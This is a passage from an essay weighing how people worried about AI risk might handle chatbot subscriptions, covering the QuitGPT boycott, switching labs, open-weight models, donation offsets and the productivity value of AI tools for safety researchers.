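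QuitGPT did get attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon deal had damaged ChatGPT's reputation with consumers, and one-star reviews in Apple's app store rose by 775% in a day. Altman admitted that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the deal, and eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that he also planned to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. He was more likely responding to bad publicity than to lost income, because he acted within days, before cancellations could have had much effect on OpenAI's income.

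An AI company gives up much less by changing a contract clause than by delaying a new model. A boycott that aimed to lengthen timelines would have to win a much larger concession than a contract change, and nobody has shown that a boycott can do that.

Bregman argues that successful boycotts are narrow and easy, and that QuitGPT is both, because it has one target and cancelling takes ten seconds. His main example is the 1955 bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that he gives no evidence that the boycott was important in ending segregation. The boycott also wasn't easy, since Black residents had to find other ways to get to work for 381 days.

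Even if Bregman is right, his argument doesn't help someone who wants to slow AI. Leaving ChatGPT is easy because other companies offer similar chatbots, and most of the best ones come from other frontier labs. These alternatives make a boycott of OpenAI more likely to succeed but less likely to reduce spending on AI.

### What happens when a customer switches

Nora, the light user, pays $20 a month, and each dollar probably adds $1.20 to $1.50 to frontier spending. The table shows roughly what she would change by doing something else with her money, if labs spend what they receive.

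| What Nora does | Change in monthly frontier AI spending |
|---|---|
| Cancels and uses nothing else | Falls by $24 to $30 |
| Moves to another frontier lab | Little change |
| Keeps ChatGPT and adds a second lab's $20 plan | Rises by $24 to $30 |
| Runs an open-weight model on her own laptop | Falls by $24 to $30 |
| Pays an independent company to run one for her | Falls by slightly less |

Switching labs changes total spending unless both would use her money the same way. Suppose an extra dollar adds $1.50 of spending at OpenAI, which still needs investors, but only 90 cents at Anthropic, which has more cash than it can quickly spend. Moving her subscription to Claude would then reduce total spending by 60 cents per dollar and delay AI by about 0.01 seconds. But if Anthropic is closer to building a dangerous system, giving it money that would have gone to OpenAI could bring the date forward.

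Many people who try a second service keep the first. YipitData found that about two thirds of people paying for both ChatGPT and Claude in December were still paying for both in June. About a quarter had kept only Claude, and 5% had kept only ChatGPT. YipitData's *37.8% of Google Paid AI Subscribers Also Paid a Rival* (2026) found similar overlap among Google's customers. Someone who subscribes to Claude in protest but forgets to cancel ChatGPT increases the AI spending they were worried about.

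### Paying the more careful lab

Some customers switch providers because they care about which lab builds the most powerful systems, as well as when those systems are built. They argue that if one lab is more careful than the others, helping it stay ahead by paying for its services makes a catastrophe less likely, even if it doesn't delay those systems. A careful lab that succeeds can also show competitors that safety doesn't ruin a business.

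The usual objection to switching providers is that the money strengthens another competitor in the race. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI spent much of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding and office tools, and pushed hard to sell its own coding products. Coding tools are the products most likely to speed up AI research. Customers who chose Anthropic because they thought it was safer may therefore have helped push OpenAI to work faster.

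Which argument is stronger depends on how much safer the preferred lab is and how much risk the added competition creates. Suppose that moving billions of dollars of subscriptions raises the careful lab's chance of winning the race from 50% to 55%. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% when that lab wins and 15% when the other does, the move lowers the overall risk by a quarter of a percentage point. But if the added competition also leads both labs to cut corners, adding half a point to the risk whichever lab wins, the move raises the overall risk by a quarter of a point. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

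Customers also have to judge which lab is more careful, and the Pentagon dispute is weak evidence for that. It showed that Anthropic would give up a government contract over surveillance and autonomous weapons, but not that it is better at keeping its models under control. Before the dispute, Anthropic had agreed to let the government use its systems for missile and cyber defence. For someone worried about losing control of AI, how each lab responds when its own tests go badly is better evidence. Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026.

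### Open-weight models

In the 2024 discussion, the user who cancelled ChatGPT recommended small companies that build products on open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, because these companies only use existing technology and aren't trying to build more powerful AI. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

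Someone who runs an AI model on a computer they already own pays only for electricity. The developer gets no fee and no conversations to train on. Models that fit on a laptop are much less capable than the best paid ones, though they may be good enough for summarising a document or correcting grammar. If someone buys a powerful new graphics card to run a model, some of the money goes to the companies that supply AI labs.

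An independent host runs larger models in a data centre and charges for access. Most of the payment covers chips, power and staff, and the model's developer often gets none of it. While chips are scarce, the host may take some that a frontier lab would have rented. Over several years, though, its demand gives chipmakers another reason to build factories, which helps the labs too.

The developer may still benefit when people use its model. Some companies that publish open-weight models are trying to build frontier AI, and wide use can help them attract staff and investors. A customer who wants to avoid this would have to choose a model whose developer has no such ambitions, or one so old that using it does little for the developer's reputation.

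### Paying and donating

Offsetting means keeping the subscription and donating enough to cancel the harm it does. The 2023 post on donation offsets gave reasons for doing this. Its author found chatbots very useful for research and thought it would be bad for the world if people who worry about AI put themselves at a disadvantage by avoiding them. But the author also believed OpenAI was behaving recklessly, and wanted to acknowledge that paying $20 a month contributed to this in some way.

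The author split $480 between MIRI and GovAI, a research centre that studies how to govern AI. Either donation would undo the effect on timelines only if it helped slow AI down, which GovAI's work on regulation might do. A donation for technical safety research instead makes AI less dangerous when it arrives, which offsets the expected harm but not the lost hundredth of a second. This is good enough for most subscribers, because they worry about timelines on account of the harm.

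The author acknowledged the main objection from effective altruism, which is that someone who wants to do as much good as possible should give wherever the money helps most, even if that has nothing to do with the harm they caused. If a malaria donation would do more good than one to an AI safety group, having a ChatGPT subscription doesn't change that. The author replied that a public offset can encourage others to do the same, because paying for it shows that the donor is serious. This works only if others hear about it and follow the example.

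An offset must also be new money. If someone already gives $1,000 a year to AI safety and calls $240 of it their offset, AI safety still receives only $1,000 a year from them.

In Dickens's model, the necessary donation had a median of 6 cents per dollar and a mean of 87 cents, but the result depends on what the recipient does with the money. In the 2024 thread, one commenter doubted that any available donation could make up for funding OpenAI, arguing that large foundations already funded the best safety projects and that the rest lacked people more than money. Another found this hard to believe because companies spend much more on building AI than anyone spends on making it safe.

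Despite that imbalance, a small field can still run out of good projects, so the value of a donation depends on what the extra money would pay for. A GovAI representative wrote under the 2023 post that a lack of money would probably prevent the organization from making hires and improvements over the next couple of years. The post's author had heard that MIRI was less short of money. Both reports are now more than three years old, so a donor would need to ask again.

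### Harms that money may not cancel

The user who called for cancellations in 2024 disliked offsetting for another reason. They compared it to an animal welfare activist eating factory-farmed meat because it saves time for helping animals, or because the activist also donates to animal charities. The user wrote that the benefits might outweigh the harm, but that a broader view of ethics would discourage this kind of reasoning.

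The commenter who had suggested offsetting replied that offsetting a subscription differs from offsetting meat. A person who eats meat takes part in killing a particular animal, and a donation that saves other animals doesn't help that one. A subscription slightly raises a risk that everyone faces. If a donation lowers the same risk by more, everyone is safer than before, and no particular person has been harmed.

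This is a good reply if the objection is about risk, but it doesn't answer someone who objects to paying AI labs regardless of the effects, like the person who compared paying them to eating at a killer's restaurant.

### When the work is worth more than the fee

People who work on AI safety often argue that they should keep paying, because the tools help them more than their fees help the labs. In 2024, one commenter said that ChatGPT had made their whole team much more productive, and that the subscription was very unlikely to speed up AI much.

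Dickens's model measures a subscription's harm by the amount of safety work needed to cancel it, so the harm can be compared directly with the safety work the subscription makes possible. At 87 cents per dollar, a $240 subscription does harm that would take about $209 of safety work to undo. If a researcher's time costs $50 an hour, the subscription has to produce a little over four extra hours of equally useful work a year to make up for that. At 3 cents per dollar, the result with 2026 spending and a multiplier of about 1.1, less than nine minutes is enough. A safety researcher who uses a chatbot every week could easily meet either threshold, unless the true cost of cancelling the harm is many times higher.

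People can easily overestimate the extra hours they gain from AI tools. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is a good reason not to rely on people's impressions. A safety organisation could measure the effect by allowing the tools for a random half of its tasks and comparing the time taken and the quality of the work.

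The saved time also has to go into work that makes AI safer. Some of it goes into other tasks, such as email, and some safety research makes models more useful, which helps labs sell them. Someone who doesn't work on safety can't use this argument, though they can donate part of what the tool helps them earn.

Finally, a subscription should be compared with the next best tool. In the 2024 discussion, one person paid $20 a month each for ChatGPT and Claude and thought they could drop to ChatGPT's free version without losing much. If a researcher could do the same work with one subscription instead of two, the second doesn't lead to any extra safety research.
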